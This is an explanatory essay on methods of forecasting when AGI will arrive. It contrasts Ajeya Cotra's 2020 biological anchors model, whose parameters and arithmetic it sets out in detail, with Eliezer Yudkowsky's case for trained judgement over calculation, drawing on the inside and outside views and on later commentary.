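# Explicit models and trained intuition in forecasting when AGI will arrive

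## The disagreement and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers call a forecast of when it will arrive a timeline, and they disagree about both the dates and how to forecast them. One long-running dispute over method began with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-making organisation. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and how fast the supply of computation was growing, then worked out when there would be enough. Her median, the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival, was about 2050.

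Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded in December 2021 with a long imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy needed to conclude "we should throw out this whole deal and start over". He didn't offer a year of his own, and called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He conceded only that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

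Both sides expected AGI within decades, and Yudkowsky expected it sooner. They disagreed about whether anyone knew enough to calculate the date, and about what a careful person should do if nobody did.

### The organisations, and why one of them wanted a written forecast

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Holden Karnofsky, who defended Cotra's report against Yudkowsky, founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so Coefficient Giving (2025) is the same organisation as the Open Philanthropy of the 2020 report. In a press release that day, it said it had directed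 more than $4 billion in giving since 2014.

MIRI is a much smaller nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky co-founded it and has written about the subject since the 1990s. Even the company Mechanize, which is hostile to his views, calls him the AI safety community's "central figure" in an essay that *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces with comments.

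In a 2022 post, the blogger Scott Alexander explained the interest of the funder, Open Philanthropy. It had about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, and so had strong reasons to get its beliefs right. Cotra called her report informal, but it ran to 169 pages and looked likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. Although a private hunch can guide one person's choices, an organisation that spends a donor's money based on a forecast has reason to want one that its staff can read, dispute and revise.

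Yudkowsky also sees this link between forecasts and funding, and he thinks it did harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post, he wrote that he believed Open Philanthropy and its circle had bad timelines, reached by invalid reasoning, and that these timelines controlled funding. He invited readers to check this claim and refute it if they could.

### What the date is a date of

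The two sides did not always forecast the same event. Cotra's report concerns transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Yudkowsky treated her result as a forecast of AGI, and so did Alexander in his retrospective on the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Transformative AI and AGI could arrive at different times. AI that matched people at nearly all intellectual work might take years to change the economy, and a set of narrower systems might change it before AGI arrives. For most of this dispute, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but it matters when someone compares two forecasts a few years apart.

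A median also doesn't show how a forecast spreads its probability. Two forecasters can both have a median of 2050 while one gives a 5% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other gives 25%, and a funder might well act differently on each. Cotra's distribution was wide, as the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue repeatedly points out. Sources also differ slightly on its median, which is 2050 in the dialogue and 2053 in Alexander's account.

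### Written out or held in the head

An explicit model is a forecast that someone calculates from written assumptions and numbers, which other people can inspect and change. The input numbers are called parameters. A reader who thinks Cotra was wrong about the yearly growth in spending on computation can enter a different figure and see how much the forecast date changes.

Trained intuition, or trained judgement, is judgement that experience and feedback have shaped and that its holder cannot fully put into rules. Yudkowsky describes "a learned, perceptual sense of which what-ifs have any force behind them", and doubts that he can pass it on in paragraphs of text. A comment under *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) illustrates this with an old story. A company calls back a retired engineer to mend a machine that keeps failing. He watches it for an hour, makes one chalk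 mark on it and bills $500: $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter likewise assigns $5 to a 169-page report and $495 to the ability to make it reach a correct conclusion.

The story assumes that the engineer was right, which the company could confirm by unscrewing the plate. A forecaster of AGI has had no comparable way to check a judgement, and a large part of the argument is about whether forecasters can earn trust in their judgement without one.

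The two methods are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A person can produce an exact year from intuition alone, and an explicit model can contain guesses. Cotra, for example, wrote that she had done very little research on one of her model's four main components. Her number for that component was a guess, although writing it down let others see it.

### Causes or reference classes

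The psychology of planning offers a different distinction, between the inside view and the outside view. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, explains it with an example from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 work, in which a team wants to know how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. The team takes the inside view if it reasons forward from the details of this curriculum and these designers, and the outside view if it looks at how long past teams took to design similar curricula. Those past teams are the reference class, the set of similar cases from which the forecast takes its figures.

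The choice of reference class is fairly easy for curricula but not for AGI. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* compares two attempts. One critic classed the expectation of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which allegedly have a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson classed a coming leap in machine intelligence with great accelerations in growth, of which he counted about four, and concluded that another was perhaps overdue. Both men were taking an outside view. The essay calls this sort of quarrel "reference class tennis".

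People often confuse this distinction with the one between written models and trained judgement. They use "outside view" to mean numbers, caution and rigour, and "inside view" to mean one person's hunch. Yudkowsky illustrates the confusion through Humbali, a character in the 2021 dialogue, who treats a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec as a "base rate" to which humble people should return. In 1988, Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers would then match the brain's computing power. He calculated that date from a theory of what causes intelligence in a machine, not from a count of how similar projects had turned out.

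Cotra's model is of the same type. Although it is quantitative, it is an inside view because it predicts an effect from a supposed cause (enough computation, used well enough). Some of its parameters are extrapolated from past trends, so its inputs include an outside view, but the structure that joins them is a causal story about AI.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky worked out his position on causal forecasts with and without numbers in a debate with Hanson, more than a decade before the 2021 dialogue. Hanson proposed checking whether the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory fit past growth-rate curves. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) admitted that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce quantitative predictions. He then sorted forecasting problems by the method that suits them.

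Yudkowsky held that when each piece of a problem is precisely predictable, a forecaster can use what he called the Strong Inside View to calculate an outcome that nobody has yet seen, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first moon rocket before it flew. The outside view does better when a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people tend to be very optimistic, as in the curriculum case, because people who imagine the course of events piece by piece leave out the troubles. He held that both methods fail when the problem is new and the underlying causes have changed, because the pieces are not predictable enough to calculate with and the past cases are no longer similar. The forecaster is then left with the Weak Inside View, which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided.

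Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If better-designed minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, technological progress ought to speed up. He was confident of this, but would not say how large the speedup would be, or even that growth would still be exponential.

Yudkowsky acknowledged two weaknesses in his scheme. He said he had partly constructed the argument after reaching its conclusion, since he had already given up numerical forecasts when his early extrapolations of Moore's law came to look silly to him. He also could not think of a past case that tested the weak inside view against plain extrapolation across a change in causes. Hanson, in his next contribution to the debate, objected that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions of his own that few other analysts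 had adopted and that had not been applied to diverse events. Hanson was not very sure of his own method either, and gave a 25–50% chance that his series of growth spurts would not continue roughly as before.

Between them the two men and Cotra supply an example of every combination:

| | Reasoning from causes | Reasoning from similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and numerical | Cotra's 2020 model: computation needed, set against computation available | Hanson's growth statistics: about four past accelerations, from which he projects another that would have the economy doubling every week to month |
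| Left to judgement | Yudkowsky's claim that far faster minds would speed up progress, by an amount he does not state | Yudkowsky's habit of moving his AGI dates somewhat later |

In the last entry, Yudkowsky uses an outside view, which may surprise readers who think he opposes them. He says in the 2021 dialogue that he shifts his timelines out a little because "actual Time seems to run slower than my attempts to eyeball it". His reference class is his own past guesses, and he applies the correction by feel.

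The claim about faster minds fits its place in the table less neatly because it is qualitative but only partly tacit. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for it in full, in words that anyone can dispute, but no rule determines when the support is lopsided enough, so that judgment is tacit. By 2021 he was relying more on tacit judgment. He accepted that he must have some implicit probability distribution over dates, but held that any such probabilities are intuitive and that nobody should expect them to be very good.

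Seen this way, Cotra and Yudkowsky both reason mainly from causes, but they disagree about whether anyone understands those causes well enough to calculate from them. In terms of the 2008 moon rocket comparison, Cotra treated AGI as similar enough to the rocket for rough arithmetic with wide margins to be informative, while Yudkowsky thought it was nothing like the rocket. Studies in which outside views beat inside views do little to settle this dispute, because they count against both of them. Comparisons of written formulas with expert judgement are much more relevant to it.

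### The dispute in order of date

- 16 January 2014. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were already arguing in these two styles in a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Muehlhauser then ran MIRI. Karnofsky drew a curve of human progress, flat for most of history and then steep, with a vertical axis that he labelled, when asked, "Stuff". He thought the steep part unusual and possibly fragile, and called this "just an outside view". Yudkowsky drew a fork between business as usual and "something weird happens", such as AI that improves itself, and said that the people most worried about existential risk expect the decisive events to lie on the weird branch.
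- November 2017. Yudkowsky published the book *Inadequate Equilibria*, in which he attacked "modest epistemology", his name for the view that one should be very reluctant to trust one's own reasoning over that of experts, peers or the majority.
- 2020. Cotra completed her draft report for Open Philanthropy.
- December 2021. Yudkowsky published his dialogue, and by 23 December it carried a link to a reply from Karnofsky.
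- 12 February 2026. Alexander looked back at the report and judged that most of its disputed assumptions had held up, while its central date now looked about twenty years too late. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* followed, and took Yudkowsky's side.

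## How an explicit forecast works: the 2020 biological anchors model

Cotra's model estimates the first year when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI. It measures computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) builds its forecast from four components: the computation required to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods, the fall in that requirement as algorithms improve, the price of computation, and the money a developer would spend on a single training run. Cotra did not know how much computation would be required, so she assigned probabilities to a wide range of amounts. The model's output is therefore a probability that TAI will arrive by each year.

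### The computation required under 2020 methods

Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so Cotra could not measure how much computation one needs. She started from the human brain, which she took as proof that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 guide to the model. The middle of that range, 10¹⁵, comes from counting the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. There are about 10¹⁵ of them, each fires roughly once a second, and each firing probably does about one FLOP of work. Cotra multiplied the figure by ten because she thought the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain, which gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run a transformative AI.

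Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Cotra got from one to the other with this formula:

> training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

- F is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the AI takes in as much as a person takes in during one second. This is the 10¹⁶ above.
- P is the size of the network, meaning the count of adjustable values inside it. Cotra's central figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.
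- K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples. She extrapolated it from the way data needs had grown with size in earlier networks, with K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8.
- H is the effective horizon length: how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the AI better or worse.

For example, an AI learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback at almost every word, so H is about a second. An AI learning to master new skills as quickly as people do might have to spend months on a new skill before anyone could tell whether a change had helped, so H would be months long.

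With the central values, the bracket comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts 32,000 subjective seconds, or nearly nine hours, the product is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. This calculation uses single values, whereas Cotra combined whole probability distributions and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ for the same case. The results differ by a factor of about seven, which is small in a model whose requirements span more than ten powers of ten.

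Because she did not know the right horizon, Cotra ran the calculation for short, medium and long ones. These are the three neural network anchors. She added three more estimates that use biology in other ways:

| Anchor | How Cotra reached the figure | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32, with upward adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
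| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with H around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with P cut to the number of bytes in the human genome and H at one year or more | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with H around nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with H around one year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
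| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a billion seconds. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that the average one did no more computing than a nematode worm, about 10,000 FLOP per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. A genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so P falls by a factor of several hundred thousand.

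Cotra then argued that if 10²³ FLOP were enough to train a transformative AI, some company would already have done so, or at least made a great deal of money from something close to one. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others.

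For the last row of the table, she assumed that if the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Under this assumption, which she called somewhat conservative, the model can never give more than a 90% chance of arrival by 2100, however fast computation grows.

### From the requirement to a year

At the 2020 price of roughly a dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP, the medium-horizon training run would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's yearly output. The other three components describe how that bill becomes payable. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary on which Cotra gave detailed feedback, sets out the rates she chose:

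- Algorithms improve, so that the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that differs by anchor.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off after falling by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run climbs quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

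Researchers often fold these trends into one quantity, effective compute: the computation used to train an AI, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the requirement. If effective compute grows by a steady factor each year, the wait is easy to calculate:

> years to wait = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

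An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the logarithm on the right is the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains in a year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses round numbers as an example. He puts the distance at twelve orders of magnitude, about the gap between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and a requirement of 10³⁵, and says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. The logarithm of 3.6 is 0.556, and 12 ÷ 0.556 is about 22 years, which gives 2042 when counted from 2020.

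The forecast date is more sensitive to the growth rate of effective compute than to the compute requirement. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude, the date moves by a little over five years. But if effective compute only doubles each year, the same twelve orders of magnitude take 40 years instead of 22. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, calls the approach the most mechanistically rigorous available but also fragile, since modest changes to its parameters can shift the result by decades.

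Cotra's median is about ten years later than the example's 2042, for two reasons the formula leaves out. The first is that growth slows. After 2025, her rates for spending, price and algorithms together multiply effective compute by at most about 2.6 a year. In the early 2040s, spending on the largest run would reach the 1% ceiling, and could then rise only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. She also assumed that better algorithms could cut the medium-horizon requirement by at most a factor of a thousand, a limit that halving every two years would reach in about twenty years. Once both limits are reached, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.36 a year. Each further order of magnitude then takes seven or eight years, compared with less than two at the earlier pace.

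The formula also omits the spread of requirements. It takes a single requirement, while Cotra put a quarter of her probability on the two anchors with the highest requirements and a tenth on no arrival this century. To reach a 50% chance overall, the model has to cover five ninths of the probability on the six anchors, and much of the rest lies on requirements that would be met only after growth has slowed.

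Alexander and Epoch AI both report that the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100 (Epoch AI gives 78%). Some of the inputs they report differ from those in Cotra's document, because Alexander rounds several anchors down and Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

### Where judgement enters

The arithmetic above is routine, and anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept the dates. But Cotra chose many of the inputs by judgement, and she usually said so.

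The model's reliance on intuition is plainest in the weights it gives the anchors. Cotra first estimated a 90% chance that a training run the size of the evolution anchor or smaller would work. She thought a figure nearer 75% was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or less. She then gave 80% to the long-horizon anchor or smaller and divided most of that among the four smaller anchors, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She wrote that this division was "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

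Cotra gave reasons for her weights. Against the genome anchor, for example, she argued that if a genome-sized network were enough, an AI that learns new video games as quickly as a person does would cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to train one despite various attempts. That is a good reason to give the anchor a low weight, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be 3%, 10% or 20%, and she had no formula for choosing the number. Part of her explanation for the medium-horizon anchor, which got the largest weight, is an intuition that begins "It feels as if".

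Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought that anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible. An AI would probably have to learn some skills with quick feedback and others with slow feedback, and the effective horizon depends on the mixture. She tried a simple version in which a fixed fraction of the training examples goes to the quickest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next quickest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, which raises the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude. If the compute available grows 3.6-fold a year, this delays the forecast date by nine years. Nobody had measured the fraction. Cotra began the project leaning towards long horizons and ended it very uncertain. She noticed that different intuitions about horizon length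 explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

Some adjustments were rougher. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor by a factor of a thousand, a number she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems need much more experience than a child does and human inventions tend to cost more to make than their natural counterparts. She left the evolution anchor unchanged, although she could think of straightforward ways to do better than natural selection, such as using smaller populations. She called this "an easy fudge" to make up for perhaps having undercounted evolution's computation elsewhere.

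Cotra could extend past trends in prices and spending, but she had to decide which trends to use and where they would stop. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computation had lately halved only every three or four years, but she chose 2.5 years because she had heard good things about upcoming chips. She based her ceiling on spending on the Manhattan Project and similar projects. Governments paid for those, so they are only indirect evidence of what a company would pay for an AI in 2040.

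Cotra gave algorithmic progress the least attention, and her admission of "very little research" refers to this component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image classifiers. They retrained successive systems to match the accuracy of a 2012 network and found that the computation required had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had been able to work directly on image benchmarks, whereas nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train an AI that did not yet exist. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and expected many readers to change it. Algorithmic progress is part of the growth rate, where a small error changes the forecast date a lot, and this estimate later contributed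 most to the forecast's error.

In 2022, Alexander put his own numbers into Cotra's public spreadsheet. He dropped the genome anchor and gave the other five equal weight, cut the ceiling on spending to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2%, and used halving times of 3.5 years for prices and 1.5 years for algorithms. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he thought was a small change. But some of his changes bring the date forward and others push it back, so the result does not show that each input matters little by itself.

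Other modellers can also reuse a written guess without repeating the work behind it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, takes its central estimate of the compute needed to train an AGI, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, from Cotra's distribution. It keeps a wide range, from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and labels the parameter highly uncertain. If it had kept only the central value, an estimate based partly on intuition would have looked much more like a measurement.

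Cotra chose to forecast AI through computation because she considered it the main bottleneck. The spreadsheet has no cell for that judgement, so someone who disagrees has no obvious number to change. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the model in September 2020, argued that this is less restrictive than it looks, because someone who expects a shortage of data can raise the computation requirement and let it fall at the rate data gathering improves. This works, but the user has to forecast data gathering first and then convert that forecast into FLOP, so most of the reasoning happens outside the model.

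### From the output to Cotra's own forecast

According to Epoch AI, Cotra rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050 for her own forecast, to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model overestimated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that had enough computation. She thought it underestimated the probability by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

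Cotra made these corrections qualitatively, then compared the result with her other beliefs. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the exercise had led her to about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. This was close to her overall view at the time, since other ways of thinking about the question did not change her estimate much. She added that her subjective probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot". In the 2020 post, she had also warned that the estimates were still in flux and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs well.

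The model estimates only when a developer could afford the computation to train one large transformative model, and it assumes that the necessary data and training environments exist. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's best-guess version gave about a 46% chance that the required computation would be attainable by 2050, which is different from a 46% chance that the AI would exist by then. Cotra thought that many systems together, like the many inventions of the industrial revolution, might be more likely to transform the economy than one enormous training run. At first she treated the single run as an upper bound on the date, since developers might find a cheaper path. She then saw reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by using it as a central estimate.

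Karnofsky put more weight on this distinction than most readers did. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be arguing mostly against assumptions that Cotra had expressly avoided. These concerned the route by which developers would reach transformative AI, and what an estimate of the computation required implies about the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard but still valued the method as a way to put limits on the date.

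## Yudkowsky's argument for trusting judgement over calculation

If Karnofsky is right that Cotra's method only puts limits on the date, some of Yudkowsky's criticism does not apply to it. But the main objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* does not depend on how Cotra set up her spreadsheet. Yudkowsky thought that nobody in 2020 could calculate the date of AGI from any biological quantity, and that a more careful calculation would be no better. He set his imaginary conversations in 1988, 1999, 2004, 2006 and 2020, and wrote almost everyone's lines himself, so the OpenPhil character makes only the arguments he gave it. At the end he answers OpenPhil with the reply he thinks someone should have given Moravec in 1988.

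The reasoning is scattered through a very long text with many digressions. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. The date of AGI depends on the computing power available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the computing power available, and ignorance of either of the other factors ruins the forecast.
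2. Estimating the wrong quantity in several ways does not produce an estimate of the right one.
3. A long report full of caveats and alternative calculations gains more authority with readers than it has earned.
4. A model good enough to time AGI should also make bold predictions about the next few years.
5. People learn from experience which assumptions tend to fail, so an experienced person can reasonably dismiss possibilities that others cannot refute.

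Yudkowsky concludes that a forecaster should discard the calculation completely and should not expect to know the date until AGI is close.

### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose someone adds that the minimum is now 200 and that the smartest people have an IQ of 190. The ten-point gap would then close in 15 years. The arithmetic is correct, and the rate may be too, but the 200 is made up, so the predicted date is worthless.

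The same structure applies to AGI, which becomes possible in the first year *t* when

> H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here H is the computing power available, K is the state of knowledge, and R is the computing power required at that level of knowledge. Moravec forecast H well. He expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second around 2010, and they did so in 2008, but AGI did not follow. He had estimated R from the brain, using a careful study of the retina. Yudkowsky objects that the brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, which differs from what engineers would need with the knowledge of 2010.

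Several commenters on the dialogue thought it misrepresented Moravec. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the 1988 book and reported that Moravec expected a personal computer to match the brain in 40 years, and machines to surpass people in every important way within 50. On that reading, 2010 was only the year when a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power, and the forecast of AGI had not failed by 2021. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, but the passages Kokotajlo quoted came from the earlier book.

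The premise also overstates how much ignorance weakens a forecast. Yudkowsky has his Moravec character point out that if computing power doubles every year, an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by only ten years. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Alexander's example, even ten orders of magnitude of uncertainty about R add only about 18 years of uncertainty about the date. So a forecaster who can put limits on R can still make a forecast, although a wide one. A commenter called ESRogs made this point about Cotra's model, arguing that forecasters can assign probabilities to the efficiency of AI systems relative to the brain, as they can to any other unknown.

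Yudkowsky answers that the brain doesn't help set those limits. It runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, or centre a wide distribution on that year. People see that such a forecast would be absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and he thinks that if they knew more, they would find forecasts based on the brain's computation absurd too.

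The analogy is weaker than it looks because computing power, unlike wattage, has driven progress in AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, argued in the comments that computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour had grown by only a few, and that plausible breakdowns attribute more of the progress to hardware. He concluded that a forecast based on inputs should give computation the most attention. This is a good reason to count FLOP, but not to use the brain as the benchmark. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that algorithms do not necessarily stay the same when the amount of labour does, so a forecaster still has to work out when algorithms and computation together will reach the human level.

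Later evidence partly supports Yudkowsky. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, algorithmic progress was 200% a year, not the 30% that Cotra assumed, so her model was badly wrong about a factor he had called hard to graph. But that comparison is possible only because people have since estimated the rate, which suggests that knowledge is easier to graph than he thought.

### Several estimates in a long report

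Averaging several estimates removes errors only if the errors are fairly independent and fall on both sides of the truth. Estimates of the wrong quantity share an error, so Yudkowsky is right that averaging more of them doesn't help. He added that the direction of this error is predictable, because as knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way to build a mind requires less and less computation. When someone calculated around 2006 that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, Yudkowsky thought the figure was ridiculously high as a guide to AGI. He did not yet know that researchers would settle on gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections and needs far less computation than an evolutionary search.

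None of this shows that Cotra estimated the wrong quantity, so Yudkowsky has to rely on his argument about the three factors for that claim. Cotra also used the spread of her anchors to express how little she knew, so they were not repeated measurements of a single number.

For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested treating the computation of evolution and the computation of a single brain as two ends of a scale, with the requirement moving towards the single brain as knowledge grows. He estimated that gradient descent had already moved it ten orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already does this, and it does, since she puts 75% of her probability on the anchors between the lifetime and evolution anchors and has the requirement fall over time. Cotra and Yudkowsky still disagree about how it falls. Cotra has it halve at a steady rate, while Yudkowsky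 expected researchers to find an approach that uses computation differently, at a time nobody could predict. He put little weight on his own suggestion, calling it "nothing but a clever argument" for people who were going to make the error anyway.

Yudkowsky's claim about authority is a prediction about how readers will react, and he gives no evidence for it. One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, jacob_cannell, defended the importance of hardware but agreed with him on this point. He wrote that people can put their own numbers into Cotra's model, but most will just look at the default median. That is plausible, but it is only one person's impression. The same worry applies to experienced judgement. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky calls himself "grandpa" and cites his decades of arguing about timelines as a reason to take his scepticism seriously. Readers may give that experience too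 much weight as well, and they have no spreadsheet to check for mistakes.

### Near-term predictions, and a sense for bad assumptions

The OpenPhil character objects that its distribution is wide, so it has not claimed to time AGI precisely and does not owe anyone detailed predictions. This is partly right, since a life insurer can estimate when half of a large group will have died without knowing who will fall ill next month. But the insurer has records of millions of lives. Cotra derived her median from an account of what leads to AGI, and that account should also imply some developments before AGI arrives.

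Cotra's model predicted spending and prices in the 2020s, but those are inputs to AI development, and they leave open what an AI system of 2025 would be able to do. Yudkowsky wanted predictions about what the world would look like on the way to AGI.

OpenPhil also asks why Yudkowsky is exempt, since his own implicit distribution must have a median too. He replies that he has never tried to make his brain produce a median and does not think the result would be "so solid" if he did. This is consistent, but it leaves other people with one less way to check whether his judgement is any good.

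Yudkowsky's account of that judgement starts from two speculations about the brain. The first is that a computer could be intelligent only if it simulated every neurotransmitter molecule, because the brain is already close to the limit of efficiency. The second is that long-term potentiation, the strengthening of connections between neurons with use, takes more computation than Moravec allowed for. Humbali finds them equally plausible, but Yudkowsky dismisses the first. He doesn't think the second very likely either, but he considers it the sort of surprise that does happen. He says he can tell the difference because he has seen how the world surprised him and people in the past.

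Yudkowsky also gave reasons in this case. Neurons in most of the brain fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do billions of operations one after another each second, and he estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy. jacob_cannell disputed the efficiency claim, noting that cells copy DNA at an energy cost within about a factor of ten of the physical limit. Another commenter answered that this concerned energy efficiency, while Yudkowsky's conclusion was about computational efficiency. Yudkowsky and jacob_cannell had both thought hard about the brain, yet they disagreed about what was too silly to consider. An onlooker can't settle that disagreement by asking which of them has the better-trained intuition, and has to examine their reasons.

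Yudkowsky also reports a failure of his own. In his debate with Hanson, he had argued that general AI methods would do at least a certain amount with little tailoring to each field. When AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared, he realised from his own reaction that he had half forgotten this was a minimum. He had focused on the direction from which people attacked his view rather than the direction in which it was likely to be wrong.

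### Why he would not name a year

Yudkowsky said he had avoided turning his intuitions about timelines into probabilities because he feared his "verbalized probabilities" would be "stupider" than the intuitions themselves. He also thought that dwelling on timelines was bad for people's mental health, including his own. However, Astral Codex Ten notes that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan 50–50 odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

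Yudkowsky's fear about verbalized probabilities goes back to his 2008 post *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, which uses the example of catching a ball. A fielder who tried to state a probability for every landing spot, update it with each glance and calculate the best muscle movements would do worse than one who simply ran for the ball. The laws of probability still apply, and a fielder who bet inconsistently on where the ball would land could lose money for certain. But the fielder's brain has its own ways of handling uncertainty, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that putting uncertainty into words makes it better.

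He then applied this to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the world. A conference speaker had put both the chance of an error in the safety papers and the chance of destruction given an error at no less than 1 in 1,000, making the risk at least one in a million. Yudkowsky objected to the numbers, though not to the worry that the papers might be wrong. He thought the numbers gave shaky reasoning "an undue air of authority". They also made it seem that another physics paper could lower the risk, although the speaker would have produced the same figures whatever the physicists had published. He proposed arguing instead about whether, as a general rule, people should ban experiments whenever the case for their safety might contain a mistake.

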